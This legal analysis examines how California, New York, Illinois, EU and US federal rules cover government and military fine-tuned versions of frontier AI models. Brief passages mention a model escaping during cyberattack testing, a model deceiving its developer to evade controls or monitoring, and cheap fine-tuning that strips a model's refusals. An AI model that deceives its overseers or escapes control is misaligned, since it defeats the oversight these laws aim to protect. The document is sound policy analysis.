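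The clause also covers only contracts between the developer and the government. Anthropic first supplied defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and AWS. If Palantir held the government contract and Anthropic had only a subcontract, the clause would not cover a conflict between SB 53 and that subcontract. A prototype agreement might also fall outside the clause, because it is not a procurement contract under federal law. But SB 53 refers simply to a contract, and a court would probably treat a signed agreement to do paid work as one.

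### Internal use and incidents

The quarterly summaries cover a developer's internal use of its own models, so California would not learn from them how an agency's analysts use their copy. If the developer's engineers train a copy to attack computer networks before delivery and test it on the company's own machines, the copy could break out during testing, and the next summary should include any assessment of that danger. California originally meant to make such assessments public but later replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's amendments.

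Incident reports are the states' best chance of hearing about a government version, because the duty does not depend on deployment or on a substantial modification. A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" that involves one of its frontier models. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
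- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer or user loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The exclusion for lawful federal activity affects only the second and fourth kinds, which refer to catastrophic risk. If a model on a military network went out of control during a lawful operation and a soldier was injured, the event would still meet the definition in all three states.

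California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Anthropic can't see the risk scores that its monitor records on Claude Gov, so it would depend on the customer to tell it about an incident, which neither law requires the customer to do.

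The states can accept federal reports in place of their own. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent incident-reporting standards, and a developer that follows it satisfies the state's incident rules. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the federal reports at the same time. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include independent audits. If the Super Intelligence Force recommends a federal duty to report incidents and Congress enacts it, this could solve the clearance problem for government versions, because the reports would go to officials cleared to read them, but New York's requirement for copies would remain an obstacle.

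### Whistleblower protection

An employee with a security clearance may be the only person able to notice that a developer skipped its tests on a classified model. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the state's act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract or company policy to prevent such reports.

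New York's final law has no section protecting whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The state's general labor law does protect many employees who report violations. California dropped contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the bill passed, so they would not cover an outside specialist whom a developer hired to test a government version of its model.

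In California, covered employees may take their concerns to the attorney general, "a federal authority" or people inside the company who have the power to act. Illinois also lets covered employees report to its emergency management agency. The federal option matters most for classified work, because an agency's inspector general has cleared staff. If an engineer gave classified details to a state attorney general who lacked a clearance, she could face federal prosecution, and no state law can prevent that. She could safely tell the attorney general unclassified facts, for example that her company had not followed its own framework for a certain product.

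The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so the protection for reporting catastrophic risks does not cover an employee who thinks a lawful military use is too dangerous. She is protected if she reasonably believes that the company has broken the act, for instance by publishing a misleading statement about its tests.

Federal law also protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report serious wrongdoing to an inspector general or a member of Congress, under section 4701 of title 10. That section excludes work with the intelligence agencies, but section 3234 of title 50 separately protects employees of those agencies' contractors. It is less certain how well these statutes fit prototype agreements, because Congress wrote them with contracts and grants in mind.

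### When a state may regulate a federal contractor

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court held that a state could not tax the national bank. Later courts extended this into a broader rule, called intergovernmental immunity, that states may not regulate the federal government's operations. A federal contract alone does not give a private company this immunity.

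The closest precedent for a state reporting law is *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), a case about liquor sold to military bases. North Dakota required out-of-state suppliers to report the alcohol they shipped to bases in the state and to label each bottle for use only on the base. The federal government objected that this raised its costs. The Supreme Court upheld both rules, the labeling rule by five votes to four. Under the leading opinion, a state rule is invalid if it regulates the United States directly or discriminates against the federal government or those who deal with it. North Dakota's rules passed this test because they applied to the suppliers and because the state's system as a whole did not treat the military worse than other buyers.

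In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law because it discriminated against the federal government and its contractors. The law made it easier for workers to claim compensation for illness, but only if they worked for federal contractors at the Hanford nuclear site. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not discriminate in this way, because they apply to every frontier developer and are more lenient toward federal work than other work.

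A state also cannot decide whom the federal government may hire. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), Arkansas had convicted a builder for working on an Air Force base without a state license. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the federal government had already found the builder fit for the job. The federal appeals court that covers California applied similar reasoning in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), when it ruled against the state's attempt to ban privately run immigration detention centers.

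The reporting duties in the three AI laws look more like North Dakota's shipping reports than Arkansas's license. The registration rules in New York and Illinois are more open to challenge, because both states bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the costs. If Illinois tried to enforce this against a developer working only on a military model, the company would cite *Leslie Miller*. The state could answer that it asks for names, addresses and owners and does not judge anyone's competence. That is a good answer, but the ban on operating without the paperwork still resembles a license.

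Enforcing a company's own safety framework could cause a more serious conflict. If the framework promises that no model above a certain level of hacking ability will run without filters, and the Pentagon orders a copy without them, a state penalty would punish the company for supplying what the military ordered. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about the escape hatch of a Marine helicopter, the Supreme Court held that state law could not make a manufacturer liable for a design feature if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer had warned of dangers it knew about. *Boyle* was about lawsuits for injury, but a developer could make the same argument against a state penalty, though it would be harder to make against a duty to disclose the risk.

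### The duty to protect classified information

Companies that do classified work must follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (32 CFR part 117), which restricts who may see classified information. The manual has the force of federal law, so conflicting state requirements have no effect.

Part 117 also bars a company from publicly releasing unclassified information about a classified contract without the prior review that the contract calls for. Even after removing the classified passages from a transparency report, a developer would have to let the agency review the rest before publishing it. The report is due before or at deployment, so a slow review could make the company late unless the agency delayed using the model.

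The agency could justify a refusal more easily in some cases than others. If the public doesn't know that a particular agency has a custom model, the model's existence may be classified, and even a redacted report would reveal it. Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, so a report limited to what the company has already said and how it tested whether the models could help with biological weapons would reveal much less.

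State officials can get security clearances through a Department of Homeland Security sponsorship program for state and local staff, set up by Executive Order 13549 in 2010. California's Office of Emergency Services and the Illinois agency both do homeland-security work, so some of their staff may already be cleared. This is less likely in New York, which put its AI office inside a financial regulator. Even a cleared official would need the federal agency involved to agree that she had a need to know. The states could ask the Pentagon for a standing arrangement that would let a few cleared officials read incident reports in a secure room. The three laws don't forbid this, but the Pentagon wouldn't have to agree to it.

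### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could replace all of these duties with a federal law, which is called preemption, but so far it has not. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

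The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act was invalid where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. By then Colorado had replaced its law with a weaker one, before any court ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, arguing that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right about the executive order, because an order to federal officials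 does not cancel a state statute. A court could still find that a particular state law conflicts with an existing federal one.

In February the White House also lobbied against a frontier AI bill in Utah, telling a legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed." The bill then died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

The Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force in October and announced it on 5 November. The new task force took over the staff and open matters of the earlier one, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Its stated priorities are foreign theft, fraud and other misuse of AI. But National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that it also coordinates the lawsuits the department brings over AI, so it could still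 sue California, New York or Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act, the most serious bill in Congress, began as a House draft that would have blocked state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft in June. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the bill in July. The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects that make up most of the three state laws.

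The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan has since proposed that federal law preempt only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. If she succeeds, courts may have to decide whether a state's law is weaker than the federal one. Illinois requires audits, unlike California, but lacks California's exception for federal contracts, so the answer could differ from one duty to the next.

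*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a debate on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said states should keep their say over matters such as fraud and children's safety and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This division makes sense for classified models, since only federal officials can routinely read the reports, but it depends on a federal duty to report. If Congress blocked the state laws without enacting anything comparable, developers would not have to tell any civilian authority about a government version of a model.

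### Whether the developer must report the agency's copy

The hypothetical developer fine-tuned its commercial model on an intelligence agency's files and supplied the fine-tuned copy only to that agency. In December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, is in force, so the question is whether it requires a transparency report for that copy.

The argument that SB 53 requires a report on the government copy begins with the law's definitions. The copy counts as a frontier model because the law adds the fine-tuning to the original training, and the developer deployed it by making it available to a third party for use. The fine-tuning changed which requests the model refuses, so the published refusal tests of the commercial version no longer describe the copy. That makes the modification substantial in any sense that matters for safety. The legislature also wrote exceptions for lawful federal activity,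 national-security redactions and conflicting contracts, which it would not have needed if government versions were outside the law altogether. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally. On this view, the developer must publish a report, redact what it must and explain the redactions as far as it can.

The developer would answer that it had not substantially modified anything. The fine-tuning took very little computation, and the developer's own framework may require new reports only for models with new dangerous capabilities. If the agency was still testing the copy, the evaluation exception might apply. A catastrophic-risk summary would have little to cover, because the agency's lawful activity is excluded. Above all, the agency will have classified the contract, and both part 117 and Section 5(d) would then prevent publication.

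Some of these replies are weak. Even a very small training run can remove a model's refusals. The exclusion for lawful activity does not cover theft of the weights or remove the duty to publish basic facts about the model. The company's own definition of a substantial modification is a much better defense, because SB 53 lets the company write it. A court could reject a definition that made no sense, but it would be reluctant to replace a reasonable one with its own.

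If the existence of a model's government version is classified, the developer cannot legally publish anything about it, even what SB 53 would otherwise require. The developer must still follow its own framework when it tests that version, but California would have no way to check. The developer has a much weaker excuse for not publishing if it advertises the government version as a product. The agency could then clear a short report for publication without revealing who uses the model or for what, and the better reading of SB 53 is that a developer that has substantially modified the model must at least ask the agency to do so.

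In 2027 the answer in New York and Illinois will depend on the same definitions, but neither state will have an exception for federal contracts. To be excused from reporting, a developer there will have to show that a federal law or regulation forbids the report. A secrecy clause in an unclassified contract might therefore excuse a developer from publishing in California but not in Illinois.

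## The European Union's exclusion for military and national-security AI

Unlike the three US state laws, the *EU AI Act* (2024) exempts outright any AI system that serves only military, defense or national-security purposes. The act regulates AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and the general-purpose models inside them. It applies to any company that sells either in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. The exemption is broad for systems, but its wording leaves real doubt about whether it also covers the models.

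### Article 2(3) and recital 24

Article 2(3) has three parts. Under the first, the act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security. The second exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, installed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third exempts systems that are not sold or installed in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes.

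artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* reproduces the passage that explains the exclusion. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law, though they cannot create duties by themselves.

The main limit on the exclusion is that it covers only AI systems whose purpose is exclusively military or national security. If a company sells the same intelligence-analysis software to an army and a police force, the software also has a law-enforcement purpose, which the act does not exempt. The company must then make the software comply with the act, although the army may still use it for military work.

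The exclusion applies to systems used "with or without modification", so it doesn't matter which of the five kinds of change a company has made. An army's use of an ordinary commercial chatbot to plan operations is as exempt as its use of a specially trained model. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for military or security purposes. That description is narrower than the law because it leaves out the commercial chatbot, which wasn't designed for the army.

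The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a contractor like Palantir as well as a ministry. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether the exclusion in an earlier draft would cover a company that develops a system on its own initiative to sell only to armed forces. The final wording appears to cover such a company. ECNL also asked whether peacekeeping and other work without lethal force would count as military, and the act still doesn't define "military".

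A system can lose its exemption. Under recital 24, if a police force uses an army's system for analyzing intercepted messages, even temporarily, the act applies to the system and the police must ensure that it complies. This may be difficult, because the army may refuse to tell them what data the developer trained it on. Many police uses count as "high-risk" under the act, but an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for such uses to December 2027. National authorities, rather than the European Commission, will oversee law enforcement's use of AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

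### Whether the exclusion covers models

The four companies' duties under the act mostly concern general-purpose models. These duties fall on a model's "provider", the company or public body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation and give information about the model to firms that build systems on it, but providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model is among the most powerful.

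The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The hypothetical developer trained its base model with 3 × 10^26 operations, 30 times the threshold.

The second and third parts of Article 2(3) mention only AI systems, while two neighboring exclusions, for scientific research and for work done before release, mention "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, the legislators therefore chose not to exempt models in Article 2(3). A developer that supplies a model to a European army would still have all the usual duties for that model, although the army's system built on it would be exempt. Recital 97 supports this reading, because under it the rules for models continue to apply after a model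 becomes part of a system.

The opposing reading relies on the first part of Article 2(3), which limits the whole act, not just its rules on AI systems. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and a regulation cannot override the treaty. It would also be odd to exempt an intelligence agency's system and then let the Commission demand documents about that system's most important component.

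The literal reading is more convincing for a model that a company built for the general market and later also sold to a ministry, while the treaty argument is stronger for one that a government commissioned for its secret services. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models don't mention the military exclusion.

### Who is responsible for a fine-tuned model

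The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. They count any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model.

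This spares the developer from notifying the Commission separately about each fine-tuned copy, but it extends the existing duties to those copies. The developer must update its documentation and keep assessing systemic risks throughout the model's life. If it trains a copy to refuse less, it can't avoid these duties by arguing that the change is too small to count, though it might be able to in California.

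The guidelines are more lenient when someone else modifies the model. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For the hypothetical model, a third is 10^26 operations, the same as the threshold in the revoked US order, so the modifier would again need about 33 trillion tokens of further training to reach it.

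The agency's run used 5 billion tokens, so it would have to be about 6,700 times larger to reach the threshold. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a run that size would cost about $210 million.

If a modifier cannot know or estimate how much computation the original model took, the threshold for models with systemic risk falls to a third of 10^25 operations. Further training of the hypothetical model would reach that threshold after about 1.1 trillion tokens, at a cost of about $7 million. That training run would still be more than 200 times the size of the agency's.

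| Who does the fine-tuning | Duties for the modified model |
|---|---|
| The developer, or a contractor acting for it | The developer's existing duties cover it, however small the run |
| An independent integrator, up to one-third | No new duties as a model provider |
| An independent integrator, above one-third | The integrator becomes the provider if it puts the model on the EU market. It documents its own changes and, for a model with systemic risk, must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties |
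| A defense ministry, for its own security work | Almost certainly none |

A ministry can be a provider, since the definition includes public authorities, but normally only if it supplies the model commercially. The guidelines exempt some internal uses from that requirement, including those that affect people's rights in the EU, and an intelligence agency's work could easily affect those rights. The ministry would then rely on the first part of Article 2(3).

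When it is unclear who fine-tuned a model, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. If a ministry uploads examples to a developer's fine-tuning service and the developer keeps the weights, the developer may be the one modifying the model. If the ministry downloads Nvidia's Nemotron and trains it on its own computers, Nvidia is not the one modifying it.

The European Commission wanted to spare the thousands of firms that adapt other companies' models from the obligations of providers, and its *General FAQ* says they become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". That is reasonable for a bank that teaches a model its product names, but the test is a poor guide to the risk of military versions, because a training run costing a few dollars can remove most of a model's refusals. The Commission could argue that removing refusals significantly changes systemic risk, since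 the guidelines aren't binding and the one-third figure is only indicative. But the assurance in its FAQ would make that argument hard to use against a small contractor.

### A version supplied only in the United States

A fine-tuned copy of a model that a developer supplies only to US agencies on American networks is not on the EU market. If American officers at a base in Germany read its translations, the third part of Article 2(3) exempts the system, even though its output is used in the EU.

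But the same developer probably sells the commercial version in Europe, and under the guidelines the two count as one model. Read literally, the guidelines would let the Commission ask about the American copy. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order companies to withdraw them from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

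A narrower reading is more sensible. The act requires providers to assess systemic risks "at Union level", so the American copy should matter only if it could cause harm in Europe, for instance if thieves stole its weights. The developer also couldn't hand over classified details without the US government's permission. A model trained for that government from the start and never supplied in Europe would have no commercial version to connect it to the act.

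An integrator could still bring the American copy into the EU by building it into a product and selling that product there. The Commission would then treat the developer as having put the model on the EU market, unless the developer had clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU. In that case, the integrator becomes the provider, so the license terms could determine who has to document the model.

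### A version supplied to a European ministry or NATO

NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system in 2025, so European military use of these products is now a practical matter. The exclusion clearly covers a system that NATO or a defense ministry uses only for military work, because it applies regardless of the type of entity doing that work. The treaty argument for exempting the underlying model is weaker for NATO, because the first part of Article 2(3) protects the powers of member states, not those of international organizations.

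The guidelines list copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as one way of putting it on the market. If the literal reading is right, the developer of a model trained solely for a European ministry could therefore have a provider's duties. If the ministry's copy is a version of a model already on sale, the developer has those duties anyway.

The biggest problem would be keeping a ministry's work secret. If the developer fine-tuned the model on messages the ministry had intercepted, it would have to add this to the technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request but must keep confidential. It might also have to update the public summary of training content, which could reveal whose messages the ministry collects.

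Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure harmful to its essential security interests. The article protects states rather than companies, but a court would be unlikely to make a supplier publish what its government customer may keep secret. The AI Office would probably see full documentation for the commercial model and little or nothing about the ministry's data.

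### A commercial model that civilians and soldiers share

If tax officials and soldiers in the same country use the ordinary version of ChatGPT, the act covers the tax officials' use but not the soldiers' military use. OpenAI keeps all its duties even with an army among its customers, because it offers the product for civilian purposes.

Soldiers benefit indirectly from the tests that the AI Act requires for civilian use, because those tests also cover the model the soldiers use unless someone switches off its filters or fine-tunes a separate copy.

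The duty to report incidents is harder to apply to military use. A provider of a model with systemic risk must report a malfunction that leads to a death, and the definition of a reportable incident doesn't exclude deaths during military use. If the chatbot gave a medic in a field hospital the wrong dose and a soldier died, the act, read literally, would require OpenAI to tell the AI Office. But because of the exclusion, the army would have no duty under the act to tell OpenAI.

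### The case for and against the exclusion

Recital 24 gives the governments' reasons for the exclusion: national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, which have their own rules for it, and security agencies have special operational needs. It calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, particularly where lethal force is used.

Critics objected well before the act passed. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warned in *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) of a "huge regulatory gap". In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, published by Tech Policy Press, Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University said that the line between civilian and military AI was blurring, that some European companies work for both armies and police forces, and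 that the act doesn't explicitly address systems with both uses. Recital 24 does address them, but a company could sell separate military and police products built on the same weights, and only the police product would have to comply as a system.

An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argued that the exclusion conflicts with the Court of Justice's case law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court held that EU privacy law still applied when governments ordered telecom companies to keep customers' data for national security. A future ruling could narrow the AI exclusion in a similar way, though the words "regardless of the type of entity" make that harder. The same article pointed out that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which isn't. A domestic intelligence service and a police unit might be subject to different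 rules when using the same software to investigate the same suspected terrorist.

The governments' argument from international law is good for decisions about the use of force but much weaker for the training of general-purpose models, because the law of war doesn't require a developer to test whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. The treaty argument doesn't rule out every EU rule on defense, because the EU has regulated defense procurement since 2009. The legislators could have exempted military use while still requiring developers to test the models they sell to armies. But someone would have to check the tests of classified versions, and the AI Office could do this only with staff who have security clearances and the agreement of each government concerned.

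## The rules that apply inside the national-security exemption

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's Article 2(3), but the definition of a "national security system" in a federal information-security law has a similar effect. Most rules on how federal agencies use and buy AI do not apply to these systems. Presidential memoranda, Pentagon directives and defense statutes apply instead, and they mostly govern how the military uses AI. A few cover a model's weights, but no published rule among them requires a developer to report a training run.

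### What counts as a national security system

Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code covers information systems that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor runs for it. Such a system is a national security system if its function, operation or use:

- involves intelligence activities
- involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security
- involves command and control of military forces
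- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
- is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions

A system also qualifies, whatever it does, if the procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

Congress excluded routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, but only from the last item on the list, systems critical to missions. A program that helps command troops is therefore a national security system even if it also processes payroll.

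The definition of a national security system applies to the system rather than the model or its developer. If the CDC uses Claude to summarize medical papers and Cyber Command uses the same weights to plan an operation, only Cyber Command's system is a national security system. Fine-tuning the model does not change a system's status.

The NSA's director and an interagency committee oversee the security of these systems. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* set cybersecurity requirements for the systems that equal or exceed those for other federal systems. Exempt systems may therefore be better protected against hackers than ordinary ones.

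### The two budget office memoranda

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its two main AI memoranda on 3 April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as people's rights or safety. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment. An agency without access to a model's weights can test the model by sending it questions. If the AI does not meet the minimum standards, the agency must stop using it.

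These rules apply to training indirectly. The impact assessment must summarize the model's data, including its training data, and include a plan to reassess the model after a significant modification. So an agency that had a contractor or anyone else fine-tune a high-impact model would have to reassess it.

OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), governs AI purchases. An agency's contracts must permanently bar the vendor from using nonpublic agency data to train "publicly or commercially available" AI without the agency's explicit consent. They must also let the agency test the product regularly, preferably on data the vendor cannot see. The ban on training, like OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT Mil, may not cover a model that only the government can use.

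| | National security systems | Other systems at intelligence agencies | Other systems at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, on use | Excluded | Covered, except for the high-impact rules and the inventory | Covered, except for the inventory |
| M-25-22, on purchases | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |

The inventory is a yearly list of an agency's AI uses, with a public version. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI that is part of a national security system from the inventories of agencies that must keep one. The Energy Department would therefore have to list a chatbot its accountants use, but not one inside a system for nuclear weapons work.

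The two exclusions also differ in a way that could matter if a model's use changes. M-25-21 excludes AI "when it is being used" as part of a national security system, while M-25-22 excludes AI "acquired for use" as part of one. If the Pentagon buys a model for office work and later connects it to a command system, the rules on use no longer apply, but the contract terms on training data should remain in force.

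M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies solicited on or after 30 September 2025, and to options they exercised after that date. The Pentagon signed its four prototype agreements in June and July 2025, so the memorandum did not initially cover them. OpenAI's later extension to June 2027 could have brought its agreement under the memorandum if the Pentagon extended it by exercising an option and if the memorandum's word "contract" includes prototype agreements. Even then, the memorandum would not cover any work for national security systems.

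### What the exclusions do not do for developers

OMB addressed M-25-21 to the heads of federal agencies, and it is legally binding only on them, according to Mondaq's *OMB directs agencies to accelerate AI adoption and devise governance strategy*. An exclusion from the memorandum reduces what an agency must do, but it cannot release a developer from a duty under another law, because OMB did not create that duty and cannot waive a state statute.

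The intelligence agency runs the copy that the hypothetical developer fine-tuned for it in a national security system, so neither memorandum applies and the agency does not have to complete an impact assessment under M-25-21. This does not affect the developer's duties under California's SB 53, which has no exception for national security systems as such.

The distinction weakens when a developer has a duty only because of its contract. M-25-22 doesn't bind OpenAI or Google, but it requires agencies to include certain terms in their contracts with them, such as access for testing and limits on the use of government data. When the national-security exclusion applies, an agency may leave those terms out, and the developer then doesn't have those duties. The exclusion doesn't remove duties that a legislature placed on developers directly.

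Classification can still stop a developer from publishing a report. But many national security systems are unclassified, and a developer that supplies a model for one of them has much less excuse for not publishing.

### GenAI.mil as the hard case

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, runs on an unclassified network at Impact Level 5. According to Vincent, ChatGPT Mil is meant to help with document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can use it for tasks such as filling out travel forms. The statute lists logistics as a routine application, but "planning" could refer to anything from moving an office to deploying a brigade.

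The Pentagon can reasonably argue that the whole portal is a national security system. The statute requires only that a system's use "involves" intelligence or command and control, which is easy to meet with so many users. The exception for routine work doesn't apply to those categories, and level 5 is the Pentagon's own grade for unclassified national security systems.

However, an officer who uses the software to draft a memo about an order is not using it to command anyone. If such loose involvement were enough, the military's email would qualify too, and the exception for routine work would cover very little.

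M-25-21 allows a better answer than either of these, because it applies to the functions that rely on AI rather than to the whole information system that contains them. The Pentagon would therefore follow the memorandum for a personnel tool built on the portal but not for a tool that helps direct forces. The Pentagon would normally decide which of its own tools the memorandum covers. Approval at level 5 doesn't settle that question, because the level also covers ordinary controlled information.

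Even if the portal is an ordinary system, the testing rules apply only to high-impact uses, so its classification matters less in practice than it seems to. A commander who relied on Gemini to decide which sergeants to promote would probably trigger the rules, but a clerk who used it to tidy up a memo would not. The contract clause on training data matters more, because it would protect what soldiers type for any task. The Pentagon does not have to list its AI uses, whether or not the portal is an ordinary system.

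The portal's status also makes no difference to Google, OpenAI or xAI under California's law, because whether a developer has substantially modified its model doesn't depend on who logs in.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024 President Biden issued separate rules for AI in national security systems through the *National Security Memorandum on AI* and a companion framework. The framework banned some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or taking humans out of steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. High-impact uses, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist, required a risk assessment, realistic testing, independent evaluation and continued monitoring. Agencies also had to keep a yearly inventory of these uses.

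The framework mainly governed how agencies used AI. It covered AI that a company developed on an agency's behalf, so it could apply to fine-tuning, but its testing rules depended on how the agency used the finished system. The memorandum itself came closer to covering training. It made CAISI's predecessor the industry's contact for safety tests of frontier models, and it directed the NSA and the Energy Department to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. Developers did not have to take part in either kind of testing.

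Trump left the memorandum in place for more than sixteen months. On 5 June 2026 he rescinded and replaced it, along with "associated guidance", in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He did not name the framework, but it was the main guidance produced under the 2024 memorandum, so it was almost certainly rescinded too.

Some of its substance probably remains. Trump told agencies to update their AI policies once new guidance appeared, which suggests that their existing policies continue until then. Several of the banned uses would be illegal anyway. In the defense authorization act for 2025, Congress also endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

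NSPM-11 gave OMB and the committee for national security systems 90 days to issue a new policy on AI in those systems, with reporting requirements. The policy must match civilian rules such as M-25-21 as far as appropriate. A policy that did so could bring impact assessments and independent review back into exempt systems. The policy and a classified annex were both due on 3 September. There is no public sign of the policy, although an agency could have circulated it without publishing it.

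Only one provision of the new memorandum covers changes to a model's weights. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that retrains a model for a classified network would have to tell the agency before replacing the old version. This comes closer than any other current federal rule to a duty to report changed weights. It is meant to protect the agency from unwelcome changes, so the developer has to notify only the agency. Nobody has to check whether a change the agency requested made the model more dangerous.

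Fine-tuned copies of a model may also be passed between agencies. Trump ordered agencies to share customized AI across the national security agencies where possible, and to set up exchanges for data and models. A copy that one agency tested for translation could then be used by another for targeting.

The June memorandum is stricter with companies than with agencies. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* explains that commanders and agency directors are responsible for keeping pace with privacy and civil-liberties rules, but no outside body enforces this. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers.

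The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) complains that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does ban unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, which is normal for presidential memoranda. Without the promised policy, the public can't tell what an agency must do to prevent a violation.

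### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's best-known AI rule, Directive 3000.09, is older than the language models. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon updated it in 2023. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a human doesn't have to approve every shot. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field.

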